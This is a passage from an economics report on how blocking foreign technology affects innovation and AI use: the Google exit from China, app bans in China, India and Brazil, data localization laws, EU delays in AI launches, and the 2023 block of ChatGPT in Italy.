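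Cao and colleagues can't fully separate the loss of knowledge from the other losses a listing causes. Huawei, for example, lost Google's services and access to newer chips, and then lost market share. Companies with American inventors on their patents probably also bought more American parts and had more American customers, so losing business could produce the same pattern as losing knowledge. Some companies may also have kept inventing but filed fewer patents, because they no longer expected to sell abroad or because they preferred secrecy once the US government was watching them.

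*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this by studying scientists, who have no market share to lose. The China Initiative, a 2018 Trump administration program, made joint research with Americans harder to arrange and fund. The paper compares Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with Chinese researchers who had worked with Europeans. Both groups lived behind the same firewall and had contacts in the West, but the program was aimed only at contacts with Americans. The average quality of publications by researchers who had worked with Americans fell significantly relative to the other group, and so did the quality of their co-authors.

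The effects on other companies are less clear. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technology fields filed somewhat fewer patents, as did companies in fields that build on the sanctioned technology. Companies in fields that supply the sanctioned ones filed slightly more, perhaps because Chinese buyers now needed a domestic source. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, also found losses downstream and gains upstream. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, reports similar gains among suppliers. But it contradicts Cao and colleagues by reporting more innovation among the listed companies' Chinese competitors, led by state-owned firms. The two samples may define a competitor differently, but it is uncertain whether the effect on competitors is positive or negative.

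American companies that had worked with Chinese inventors also patented less once the sanctions reached their field, although American companies as a whole showed no significant change. In the formula, this means that cutting the follower's k also lowers the leader's g, at least for the part of the leader's industry that had been learning from the follower.

### How far to trust the estimates

The comparison groups all have problems. Economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong share a language and much of a culture with those on the mainland, but mainland universities were changing fast in these years for reasons unrelated to Google. Hussinger and Palladini acknowledge this and call their comparison group "second best". Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies within the same industry and province. But all of those companies lost Google, and anything else that favored the ones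 working from domestic technology, such as a new subsidy, would look like an effect of Google's exit. Zheng and Wang's 2014 date coincides with the broader wave of blocking that Sun describes, so their 8% may include the effect of losing other foreign websites.

These studies have different weaknesses. A sudden change in mainland universities can't explain why companies that cited foreign patents fell behind other companies in the same province, and a subsidy for domestic technology can't explain a fall in economists' publications. It is therefore fairly certain that losing access slowed innovation, but less certain by how much, because every team measured innovation by papers, patents or citations.

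Some of the 30% fall in citations may reflect lost visibility rather than worse research, because many readers of Chinese economists are Chinese and also couldn't use Google to find the work after 2010. Patent counts, on the other hand, can hide harm to innovation. Economists writing on the website VoxChina found that technological decoupling from the United States was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and market value for firms. A company without foreign technology may file many patents on things that foreigners already do better.

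Hussinger and Palladini also dropped 39,508 authors who had not published both before and after 2010. This made the comparison cleaner but left out everyone who started a career after Google left. The 28% therefore applies only to researchers who had built their working habits around Google. Newcomers who never had it may have found other ways to work.

Meanwhile, Chinese innovation as a whole kept growing. Cao and colleagues count fewer than 140,000 patents a year filed by Chinese applicants in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, which is growth of roughly 11% a year. At that rate, even if every applicant were affected, a one-time loss of 10% would cancel about one year of growth, and a loss of 28% about three years. A real loss could therefore be hard to see in the national total.

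Patent quality is harder to reconcile with a large loss. In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues used a language model to rate the importance of Chinese patents from their abstracts. Average importance fell between 2000 and 2010, while Google was growing in China, and has risen more recently, without Google. It might have risen faster with Google, but other factors clearly outweighed the loss. Boeing and colleagues also found that Chinese patentees now depend much less on foreign knowledge. This could mean that the industry is maturing or that inventors can no longer find foreign work, and citation counts can't show which.

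### From a search engine to an AI model

Baidu was a poor substitute for Google in 2010 because it ranked Chinese-language pages first and mixed advertisements into its results. In a national survey, 44% of respondents complained of "garbage information and bad links". Chinese AI models are much better substitutes for American ones. The best of them was about three months behind in early December 2026, by Raschka's count. A Chinese economist who asks Kimi instead of ChatGPT for the literature on minimum wages will probably get a usable answer that includes foreign papers. For this kind of work, 28% looks far too high as a forecast of an AI block's effect in China today.

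In other countries, the effect of losing access depends on which models remain available. A country that loses the American models but can still run Chinese open weights is in much the same position as China. A country that loses both would be worse off than China was in 2010, because China still had Baidu.

Losing a tool also differs from never having had it. Hussinger and Palladini point out that losing access does immediate harm because it interrupts work in progress, while the benefits of new access take time to arrive. OpenAI has never served mainland China, so few people there had built their work around official access to ChatGPT. The Google studies are therefore a better guide to cases where people suddenly lose a model they rely on, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

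Some differences between the two cases suggest that blocking AI would cause a larger loss than blocking Google did. Google helped people find others' work, whereas an AI model does some of the work itself. Few users would have noticed if Baidu had been three months behind Google. But an AI model three months newer may finish jobs on which the older one fails, so a user limited to the older model would lose the finished job, not just some time spent searching.

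For people who build AI models, the blocked product is also something to study and distill. The Google studies don't address this, because economists and most inventors don't build search engines. Baidu's engineers would be a closer comparison, because they lost easy access to Google, the best search engine in the world, while their employer gained many of Google's users.

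## Did firewalls and app bans build domestic rivals?

The extra customers that companies such as Baidu gain from a block help a country catch up only if the companies use the income to improve faster, which would be a higher r in the leader-and-follower model. China, India and Brazil have all shut out large foreign internet services, for between 39 days and more than 15 years. Domestic companies took over most of the market only in China, which had also removed nearly every other foreign company that could have served the same people.

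### China's protected market

China closed its market one service at a time. According to *Censorship as a Non-Tariff Barrier to Trade* (Cory, 2020), it blocked YouTube for good in March 2009, Twitter that June, Facebook the same year, Instagram in 2014 and WhatsApp in 2017. In cloud computing, China relied more on licensing rules that limited what Amazon and Microsoft could offer than on blocking.

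Cory was testifying to a US Senate subcommittee for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for policies favorable to American technology companies. Cory estimated Google's lost revenue by multiplying the yearly revenue of all search engines in China by the share Google might have had. If Google had kept its 2010 share of 37%, it would have earned $32.5 billion more between 2013 and 2019. If its share had grown as it did in South Korea, it would have earned $61.3 billion more. The estimated loss for 2019 alone was between $7.7 billion and $17.2 billion, or 5% to 11% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

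Cory also estimated that Amazon and Microsoft lost $1.6 billion of cloud revenue in 2017 and 2018. Cory calls this conservative, but it is the higher of two results. It assumes the two companies would have had the same market share in China as in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. Using their share of the whole region, including China, gives about $660 million.

All of these figures assume that American companies would have done about as well in China as they did elsewhere or had done before, and Cory concedes that nobody can know how the market would have divided. The figures also leave out what blocked companies still earn from China. Chinese companies use Facebook to reach customers abroad, and advertisers based in China brought it an estimated $5 billion in 2018, about 10% of its sales. Alphabet's revenue grew by more than 11% in 2019, so losing China seems unlikely to have slowed Google's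 research much.

Google's former users seem to have spread across several Chinese companies. Cory puts Baidu's market share at 63% when Google left and 70% in December 2018. By then, Microsoft's Bing was the only major foreign search engine still available, and it had 2%. If those counts are comparable, Baidu gained only a small part of Google's third of the market, and most of the rest went to smaller Chinese engines such as Sogou.

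The firewall also let a lot through. Sixteen banned foreign apps still ranked among the top 1,000 in Apple's Chinese app store in 2016, as did 49 VPN apps that people needed to use them, according to Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*. In January 2017 the government prohibited VPN services it had not approved, and by March 2018 all 49 were gone from the store.

Wang used the crackdown as a natural experiment. App categories such as chat and news, where the firewall blocked major foreign apps, suddenly became better protected, while categories such as banking and weather did not change. Market concentration rose by 146 points in the first group relative to the second, on an index that adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A merger between companies with 10% and 7% of a market would raise the index by about as much. The rise came where banned apps had been popular,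 which suggests that foreign competition had been holding the Chinese apps back. The 146-point estimate is rough because Wang had to estimate usage from the number of reviews.

The protected companies used their stronger position to collect more data. Permitted apps in the censored categories asked for significantly more permissions, such as access to a phone's location, but their functions became no more complex than those of comparable apps. Wang attributes the extra permissions to users having fewer alternatives, which gives apps less reason to respect their privacy. Many of these companies were already well established by 2017, so the result is weak evidence about whether protection helped them early on. The measure could also miss improvements that add no new functions, such as better video recommendations.

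Exports are a better sign that a protected industry has become competitive, as they were for French cotton. ByteDance built its short-video business in China, where YouTube had been blocked since 2009, and then took TikTok abroad. In early 2024, TikTok's advertisements could reach 98.6 million adults in Brazil, more than four times as many people as X's, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2024* (2024).

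### India without TikTok

TikTok had about 200 million users in India when the government banned it and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after border skirmishes with China. The ban applied to app stores and also stopped the apps from working on phones that already had them, according to Gosain, writing for the Internet Society. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

Indian apps gained first. Roposo, which had existed since 2014, added 22 million users in two days, according to its founder, whom Qu cited in the *South China Morning Post*. The app-data company Sensor Tower counted four apps that launched around the time of the announcement: Moj, Josh, MX TakaTak and LitLot. Even Zili, made by the Chinese phone company Xiaomi, went from about 3 million installs in the three weeks before the ban to nearly 8 million in the three weeks after it.

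In August 2020, less than two months after the ban, Instagram launched Reels, its own feed of short videos, and YouTube followed a month later with Shorts. Both already had huge audiences in India. Apptopia, another app-data company, found that about a year after the ban Instagram had become its main beneficiary.

The best measurement comes from an economist hired by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, for an antitrust case. The economist compared India with a "synthetic India", a weighted average of other countries where use of Meta's apps had followed the same path before India banned TikTok. Nine months after the ban, time spent on Instagram had risen about 150% in India and about 25% in the synthetic version. Time on Facebook had risen over 60% in India and had not changed in the synthetic version. Meta wanted to show that TikTok competes with its apps, so it stood to gain from a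 large number, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The comparison does not cover time spent on Indian apps.

By the end of 2023, Indian video apps together had about 250 million users, compared with 362 million for Instagram and 462 million for YouTube, according to The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). These totals don't show where TikTok's users went, because many people use several apps and many already had Instagram and YouTube in 2020. They do show that Indian apps kept a larger audience than TikTok had when it was banned. However, an app with many users can still be a poor business if those users spend most of their time elsewhere. ISAS (2023), a research institute at the National University of Singapore, concluded that Moj, Josh and Roposo had raised money and increased their valuations, but that none had become a success.

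Some of the other entrants disappeared. The Indian company ShareChat bought MX TakaTak, while Tiki, Mitron and Trell left the market, according to BeerBiceps SkillHouse's *Indian Social Media after Tiktok Ban*. BeerBiceps SkillHouse trains video creators and is not a research organization, but it plausibly explains the disappearances by how people got the apps. Instagram and YouTube came installed on new phones, while the Indian apps required a download of 50 to 100 megabytes, a lot for a cheap phone with little storage.

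Amit Ranjan, a co-founder of the presentation-sharing site SlideShare, predicted this outcome in 2020. He said Facebook or Google would add TikTok's features and wipe out the local apps' advantage, according to Inc42's *India Uninstalls China, Geopolitics Goes Digital?*. An investor quoted in the same article said that protection "just rewards mediocrity". That claim went untested because the Indian apps were protected only from TikTok.

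Outside short video, Indian companies may have gained a little more. Their share of the 100 most downloaded apps in India rose from 29.1% in 2019 to 36.6% (Sawhney, *Downloading now*, 2024). But India also restricted Chinese investment and supported domestic companies during these years (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2024), so the bans can explain only part of the increase.

India's TikTok ban badly hurt video makers in villages and small towns, who ISAS found could not rebuild their audiences on other platforms. The average Indian user had a close substitute within weeks, but a farmer with a million TikTok followers had to start again on an app already dominated by other creators.

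### Brazil's 39 days without X

Brazil briefly banned X, formerly Twitter, to enforce court orders, not to protect a domestic industry. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes suspended X on August 30, 2024, because it had refused to remove accounts. Anyone who used a VPN to reach it risked a fine of about $9,000 a day, according to PBS's *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X* (2024). X paid its fines, blocked certain accounts and returned on October 8.

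| Measure in Brazil | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts on X per day | 616,000 | 140,000 | 482,000 in the first month |
| X's potential advertising audience | 22.1 million (early 2024) | | 16 million (early 2025) |
| Threads, daily app users | 5 million | About 8 million | |
| Bluesky, daily app users | 40,000 | About 400,000 | |

The 140,000 posts a day are an average for August 31 to September 7. The app figures are based on Sensor Tower estimates reported by Shah (2024) in *MMM*, and their "during" values cover only the ban's first two days. Bluesky grew by nearly 900%, but Threads, which belongs to Meta, gained about eight times as many daily users. X had 11 million daily app users in Brazil in August 2024, and the two rivals together picked up roughly 3 million of them at most in those two days.

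Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, found nearly half a million accounts created shortly after the ban, the great majority of them using Portuguese. Activity in this group rose suddenly and then faded, and they concluded that most of its members had probably gone back to X. In June 2025, Bluesky was still much less popular than X, according to the Reuters Institute's *Brazil* (2025).

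X did not fully recover either. FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma*, the source of the figures on political posts, reports an average of 593,000 a day between X's return and mid-December. That is about 15% below the January to August average, even though the later period included an attack on the Supreme Court and other events that provoked debate.

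The advertising figures show a larger fall, 27.9% in a year, according to ANBIMA, a Brazilian financial industry association. X's worldwide audience fell by 12% over the same period, so a crude difference-in-differences estimate of the ban's effect is 16 percentage points. That probably overstates the effect, because X's audience in Brazil had already dropped by 8.4% in the three months before January 2024. DataReportal also warns that X's own figures fluctuate oddly.

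Brazil's five-week ban on X moved users to Threads and Bluesky, which are also American. No Brazilian company had a similar product ready, and starting to build one made little sense when the ban could end any day.

### What the three cases have in common

| Case | Size of the market | Length | Strong foreign rival still available? | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's firewall | About 800 million internet users in 2019 | Since 2009 for the main social and video services | No, except to VPN users | Chinese companies |
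| India's TikTok ban | About 200 million TikTok users | Since June 2020 | Yes, Instagram and YouTube | American companies, with smaller gains for Indian ones |
| Brazil's X ban | About 11 million daily app users | 39 days | Yes, Threads and Bluesky | American companies |

Brazil's ban was too short to produce a domestic rival, but length does not explain the difference between China and India. India's ban has lasted more than six years, and its 200 million short-video users are enough to support several companies. The clearest difference is that India banned only Chinese apps and left American ones available. Three cases can't settle the matter, since China and India differ in many other ways, but Nepal's TikTok ban points in the same direction. *Regulating Social Media* (2025) reports that the alternatives Nepalis named in a survey were also foreign, mainly Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

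A government that wants a ban to create a domestic producer therefore probably has to remove all the strong foreign competitors and keep them out for years. This harms users much more than removing one. When India banned TikTok, users could switch to Instagram Reels. China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter within a single year, so its users had to rely on whatever domestic companies could build.

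For AI, this implies that banning one foreign chatbot while leaving the others open would mostly change which foreign company people use. A domestic chatbot would be in an even weaker position than Moj or Josh were, because Instagram needed a few weeks to copy TikTok's format, while the remaining foreign AI companies would already have better models. But people can switch chatbots without persuading their friends to join them, so a domestic chatbot that was good enough could win users faster than a social network could.

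### Would China's companies have grown anyway?

China has a huge population, a language that foreign companies handle badly and plenty of good engineers. Perhaps its internet companies would have beaten foreign rivals at home without the firewall, in which case the Chinese example doesn't show that protection builds domestic rivals.

The timing supports this objection for some services. Baidu was well ahead of Google before Google left. WeChat, which Tencent launched in 2011, dominated messaging in China years before the government blocked WhatsApp in 2017. Amazon closed its Chinese marketplace in 2019 because few people used it, not because of a block.

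South Korea is the closest comparison for how Chinese search might have developed without a firewall. Naver, a Korean search engine, had 77% of the market in 2007, against 1.7% for Google. Google eventually overtook Naver by page views, but Naver still led in a 2018 count of mobile search users, 39% to 29%. So a domestic search company survived more than a decade of open competition in a country with less than a twentieth of China's population. Baidu would very likely have survived too, though with a smaller share than it has had without Google.

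However, foreign companies that China had not yet blocked never competed on equal terms. They had to censor their services, and the authorities throttled Google's search engine for a long time before fully blocking it, which made it seem slow and faulty to Chinese users. A company that expects to be shut out has little reason to invest, so the threat of a block protects domestic companies even before a block happens.

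Wang's results also count against the objection. When people lost their VPNs, concentration rose in just those categories where the banned apps had been popular. Losing VPNs would have changed little if Chinese apps had been winning purely on merit. India has as many people as China and a large software industry, yet American companies still lead its short-video market, so size and talent don't seem to be enough when strong foreign rivals are already there. Language may explain some of the difference, since India's many English speakers make it an easier market for Americans.

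The evidence suggests that the firewall mattered least in messaging and online shopping and most in video and social networks, where China blocked the leading foreign services in 2009, before most of its people were online. The firewall gave China's internet industry a much larger share of the home market, though it probably did not create that industry. In short video, the resulting products were good enough to sell abroad.

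China was also careful about what it blocked. On January 21, 2013, it cut off GitHub, the American site where programmers share code. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China operations, protested that the block would isolate Chinese programmers and make them less competitive. The site was back two days later. Chinese companies kept a tool they needed to build products, while the foreign products stayed blocked. A government could try the same approach with AI by blocking foreign chatbots for the public and leaving APIs open to developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse Chinese customers, so China can no longer make that choice alone.

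## Do data localization laws slow AI?

The cost of a data localization law depends mostly on whether it also forbids sending the data abroad. Available estimates suggest that requiring companies to keep a local copy costs very little, while a general ban on transfers costs a lot. AI companies can reduce the effect of even a ban by running their models inside the country. Europe's late AI launches were due mainly to privacy rules on training data, not localization laws, and no new delays appeared in early 2026.

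### From a local copy to a ban on transfer

By early 2023, about 40 countries had nearly 100 data localization measures in total, according to *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025). The table below adapts the categories in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

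| Kind of rule | Example | What a company must do to use an AI model abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on transfer, but no storage duty | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Use a legal route for the transfer, such as an approved contract |
| Local copy | Sweden's Accounting Act, which covers accounts for seven years | Keep a copy in Sweden, then send the data |
| Local storage, with transfer in listed cases | Australia's health records law | Send data only in the cases the law lists |
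| Local storage, with transfer banned or approved case by case | Article 37 of China's Cybersecurity Law; Indonesia's Regulation 71 | Get an exception, or find a model that runs inside the country |

Most data localization laws cover particular industries, such as banking and telecommunications, and only 14% directly target personal data. India is fairly typical. Its central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in the country since 2018, but its 2023 privacy act lets other personal data leave unless the government restricts the destination. Russia's law is broader. Since 2015 companies have had to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia, and in 2016 the government blocked LinkedIn for not complying. Article 37 of China's Cybersecurity Law applies to operators of "critical information infrastructure" and to "important data", which the OECD and WTO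 count among the less well-defined categories.

The GDPR does not require companies to store data in Europe. They may send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, or anywhere else under approved contract clauses and similar safeguards. But the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for transfers to the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and the current one dates from 2023. A company that fears a third ruling may keep its data in Europe, so rules that allow transfers under certain conditions can still lead to some localization.

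### How a data rule reaches an AI system

*AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalog of AI risks, warns that restrictions on moving data between countries can shrink the available training data and make it less representative. This matters little for general chatbots, because developers train them largely on public web pages, books and code, which laws on payment or health records don't cover. The restrictions matter more in medicine. If five countries each have 2,000 scans of a rare tumor, a model trained on one country's scans would, by the usual statistical rule, have about 2.2 times (the square root of five) the sampling error of a model trained on all 10,000.

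Hospitals can avoid some of this loss by moving the model instead of the scans. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends only the updated parameters to a coordinator, which averages them into a shared model. This method, called federated learning, is slower and requires computers at every hospital. The parameters can also reveal something about the patients, so a strict regulator might still object.

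Localization also affects the use of a finished model. A bank employee who asks a chatbot to summarize a loan file sends that file to wherever the model runs. Under a rule like Sweden's, the bank keeps a copy and sends the file. Under the EU's rules, it needs a valid legal route, which takes a large bank's lawyers some work. Under a ban, it has to use a model inside the country or do without. These rules would hardly affect people asking for recipes, so they mainly affect banks, hospitals and public offices.

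A developer can also move its model to where the data is. A 10-gigabit line can transfer a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. Once the developer has copied the model to a data center in Frankfurt or Mumbai, local customers' prompts can stay in the country. In February 2025, OpenAI began offering European business customers regional data storage and regional handling of some API requests. It extended the offer to India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea that May. Microsoft completed a similar program for its European cloud customers in February 2025. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude from European data centers.

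Customers have to check whether an offer to keep data in a region covers processing as well as storage. OpenAI's first such offer for business users of ChatGPT promised only to store their data in Europe, so OpenAI could still process it elsewhere. That would satisfy a law that requires a local copy, but not one that bans transfers abroad.

Local hosting also costs money that a provider may not recover in a small market. If hosting cost $5 million a year regardless of use, the provider would need $5 a year from each customer in a country with a million paying customers, and $250 from each in a country with 20,000. A localization law therefore probably delays AI more in a small country than in India or Germany, even if the laws are worded the same.

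The strictest localization laws are often in countries where foreign AI companies are absent for other reasons. If China or Russia repealed its localization laws, little would change for its banks, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve either country.

### What the simulations estimate

The OECD and WTO estimated the cost of localization with a computer model of the world economy. They asked businesses how much various rules would raise their costs, and they estimated from trade data how exports respond to digital restrictions. They then used both in the model to simulate every country changing its laws at once.

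| Scenario for all economies | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all localization rules | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| Require local storage but let data leave | +0.04% | +0.19% |
| Require local storage and ban transfers in finance, telecommunications and IT services | −0.56% | −0.95% |
| Require local storage and ban transfers in every industry | −4.63% | −8.49% |
| Restrict transfers in every industry, with storage rules unchanged | −4.53% | −8.45% |

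Universal storage duties slightly raise GDP in the second scenario because they would replace stricter rules in some countries. The report's executive summary instead gives a loss of under 0.1%, but both figures are close to zero. In the last two rows, adding a storage duty to a general restriction on transfers increases the loss by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the restriction causes nearly all of the loss.

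In a questionnaire completed by only 85 businesses in 32 economies, respondents expected a requirement to store data locally to raise their data management costs by 16% on average, and by about 55% if transferring data abroad were also banned. Around 30% said they did not know. The OECD and WTO describe these scenarios as hypothetical and recommend paying more attention to how the costs arise than to the exact numbers.

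The model also omits economies of scale, which could let a protected industry grow into a competitive one, as French cotton spinning did under Napoleon's blockade. It doesn't include AI either. Its trade data are from 2017, before banks were sending loan files to chatbots, so a ban on transfers today would probably cost more in any industry that can't get a local AI model.

### What happened to real companies

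Measured effects are smaller and less certain, and none of the main studies isolates localization. Ferracane, Kren and van der Marel (2018), in *Do Data Policy Restrictions Impact the Productivity Performance of Firms and Industries?*, scored the strictness of countries' data rules from 0 to 1 and used the scores to study companies in EU countries, Japan and South Korea from 2006 to 2015. Tighter rules were associated with lower productivity (what companies produce from their workers, equipment and materials) in industries that depend heavily on data, such as telecommunications, relative to industries like construction. This is the pattern we would expect if data rules hurt productivity.

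However, the result held up better for rules on using data at home, such as privacy rights and record-keeping duties, than for rules on sending data abroad. The effect of the cross-border rules became statistically insignificant in several checks, such as when Ferracane and colleagues used industry totals instead of company-level data, but more than doubled when they measured dependence on data by software spending. An effect that changes this much with the method is weak evidence that localization in particular lowers productivity. The scores also depend partly on judgment. Two of the researchers worked for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors free trade, and its database lists only measures it considers costly or disproportionate.

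*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of what companies did with their data. It uses a global cloud-computing company's records from 2015 to 2021 and a difference-in-differences method to compare EU companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Two years later, relative to the American companies, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing.

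This behavior was consistent with a 22% rise in the cost of data. Companies in the study could not easily replace data with computing, so they cut back on both. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most companies spend little on data. Software companies, which include AI developers, had the largest increase, at about 0.6%. The cost of data rose more for small companies than for big ones.

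A localization law might have quite different effects from the GDPR, which imposes many duties besides its transfer rules, such as reporting breaches and answering deletion requests. Demirer and colleagues also excluded multinational companies to get a clean comparison, and those are the companies most likely to send data across borders. Some of the 26% may be data that companies had kept for no good reason.

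Only one of the studies looks at AI products directly. Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, followed 35,575 popular mobile apps from 2015 to 2020 and estimated how much AI each contained from its developer's patents. AI raised an app's number of foreign users more than tenfold on average, but the gain was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on cross-border data. According to the slides of Chen (2025), *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation*, a newer version of the study estimates that AI tripled digital exports and that data rules still cut the gain by about half.

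Sun and Trefler counted the foreign users of each app, which is closer to market share than to AI user share, so their result does not prove that data rules halve the spread of AI. Some people who did not use a foreign AI app may have used a domestic one instead, and Chen raised the related question of whether restrictions merely divert trade. Sun and Trefler also note that the countries with strong restrictions are usually autocracies. Many autocracies also censor foreign apps, so censorship rather than the data laws may have kept users away. The study ends before ChatGPT appeared.

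No study seems to have measured how data localization laws affect the share of people using AI or how long a country waits for a new capability. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of national AI strategies, notes that researchers still need to study how China's localization rules affect the flow of knowledge across its borders.

Because data localization laws are narrow in scope, researchers should be able to study their effect on AI use within one country. India's central bank, for example, restricts where payment data can be stored. A researcher could compare AI use in Indian payment companies and Indian retailers, before and after AI services became available from Indian data centers. Both groups have the same language, internet and chatbots, so the comparison would avoid many of the differences that make countries hard to compare.

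### Late launches in Europe

The most direct evidence of a data law delaying AI comes from the EU. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases came late or never to the EU, and 7% to the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power.

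The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Localization is a separate problem, because moving a model to a server in Frankfurt doesn't resolve a regulator's objection to its training data. The study relies on public sources for the companies' reasons, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame the law.

Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the gap between 11% and 7% can't come from large differences in the text of the law. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. A government may therefore be able to shorten delays by telling companies sooner what they must do, without weakening its privacy law.

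Few of the delays affected the frontier. The UK was never late in getting the model that ranked highest on general ability. The EU was late once, in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 71 days to reach European users as a web app, though developers there could use it through the API from the first day. That wait was shorter than the 93 days by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in early December 2026.

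Delays have also become rarer. None of the models that the four companies released publicly between January and May 2026 came late to the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that companies have become better at compliance and that regulators have clarified the rules. It adds that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period the study covers.

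Products built on the models have had longer delays. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the United States, and Meta's assistant took 18 months, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. *Consumer waiting game* (Markeviciute, 2025) reports that American technology products in general arrive three to five months late. But Germans who couldn't use Meta's assistant could still use ChatGPT, so these delays changed which company supplied the AI more than whether people had any.

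In a survey by ACT, a lobby group for app developers, six in ten EU and UK startups and small technology companies reported delayed access to frontier models. This is much higher than GovAI's figure, but both can be right because ACT counts companies that have noticed a delay, while GovAI counts delayed releases. If 11% of releases are late and a company follows eight of them, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.89⁸, or about 61%. GovAI's figure better describes how often Europe has to wait.

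Europe's consumer organization BEUC rejects the idea that consumers lose anything. Its spokesperson Sébastien Pant said that if companies can't guarantee that their AI products obey the law, those products are "simply not safe to be released". This is a fair reply when regulators have found a product unlawful, but a weaker one when a company delays because nobody has told it what the law requires, which GovAI found to be part of the EU's problem.

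### Does localization bring in computers?

Governments have reasons for these laws besides AI. According to the OECD and WTO, they want to protect privacy, let regulators inspect records, guard national security, secure data against attackers, and develop domestic digital industries. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, defends governments' freedom to pursue such aims. It criticizes trade agreements modeled on the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement for limiting how governments can regulate data flows or require local storage. *2025 Trade Barriers for Digital Exports* (2025), from the American technology lobby CCIA, says local storage requirements are often protectionist.

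The case for data localization is strongest when regulators need to inspect records. A bank supervisor shouldn't have to ask a foreign court for a lender's records, and requiring the lender to keep a local copy, the cheapest kind of localization, solves the problem.

Privacy is a weaker argument for localization. American law lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are, so they may be able to obtain a German hospital's data from an American cloud in Frankfurt. Localization can also make data less secure by spreading it over more sites that need protection. Ukraine relaxed its own localization rules shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 so that government data could move to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles.

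The remaining argument is that localization laws attract data centers, which a country can then use for AI. A rough calculation suggests that storage requirements attract very little data center capacity. If 1.4 billion people each made 1,000 payments a year and each record took up a kilobyte, the records would fill 1.4 petabytes a year, or about fifty 30-terabyte hard drives before backups. Storing them also requires none of the specialized chips that AI models run on.

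A rule that requires local processing should attract more computing capacity, because foreign AI companies then need chips in the country to serve customers there. But no study appears to separate the capacity such rules brought in from the capacity that would have come anyway. Companies also choose sites for cheap electricity, good connections and nearby customers, so a new data center in Mumbai is weak evidence that Indian law attracted it. In the OECD and WTO's questionnaire, around 70% of businesses doubted that localization helps with aims such as domestic innovation, or were unsure. They would have to pay to comply with the rules, so their opinion isn't neutral.

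Large countries can bargain for more than small ones because companies are less willing to leave them. But having a data center in the country doesn't give local companies control over the AI it runs. A foreign company can store Indian payment records in Mumbai without sharing them with an Indian startup, and it can host a closed model there without letting anyone else copy it. It can also switch the model off from abroad. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models for everyone in June 2026, a law requiring the company to process data locally would not have kept them running.

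## What happens to work when an AI service is switched off?

In spring 2023 Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks, and in June 2026 Anthropic's customers everywhere lost its best model for 19 days. Losing ChatGPT probably cut Italian programmers' output by a few percent, though the studies disagree. No one has detected an effect from losing Anthropic's model. Much of the difference probably comes from what people could still use.

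Most of the evidence is about programmers, because the code-sharing site GitHub publishes a dated record of every change to a public project, and few other jobs leave such a record.

### What Italians could still use

Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT left some other AI services available. On the morning it began, a user wrote in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company's API and Microsoft's Bing were still running. TribLive, an American news site, had predicted that the order would not affect products like Bing's chatbot, which uses OpenAI's technology under license. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that at the time mainly completed lines of code as they typed.

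*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) says that Italians could also still reach Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. This seems to be a mistake, since *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. *Beyond Code* also says that no alternative chatbot was available, but Bing was.

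To check whether programmers had switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. This would fit with some programmers having switched, but the gap is well within the margin of error, so the researchers concluded that few had.

### Three estimates for Italian programmers

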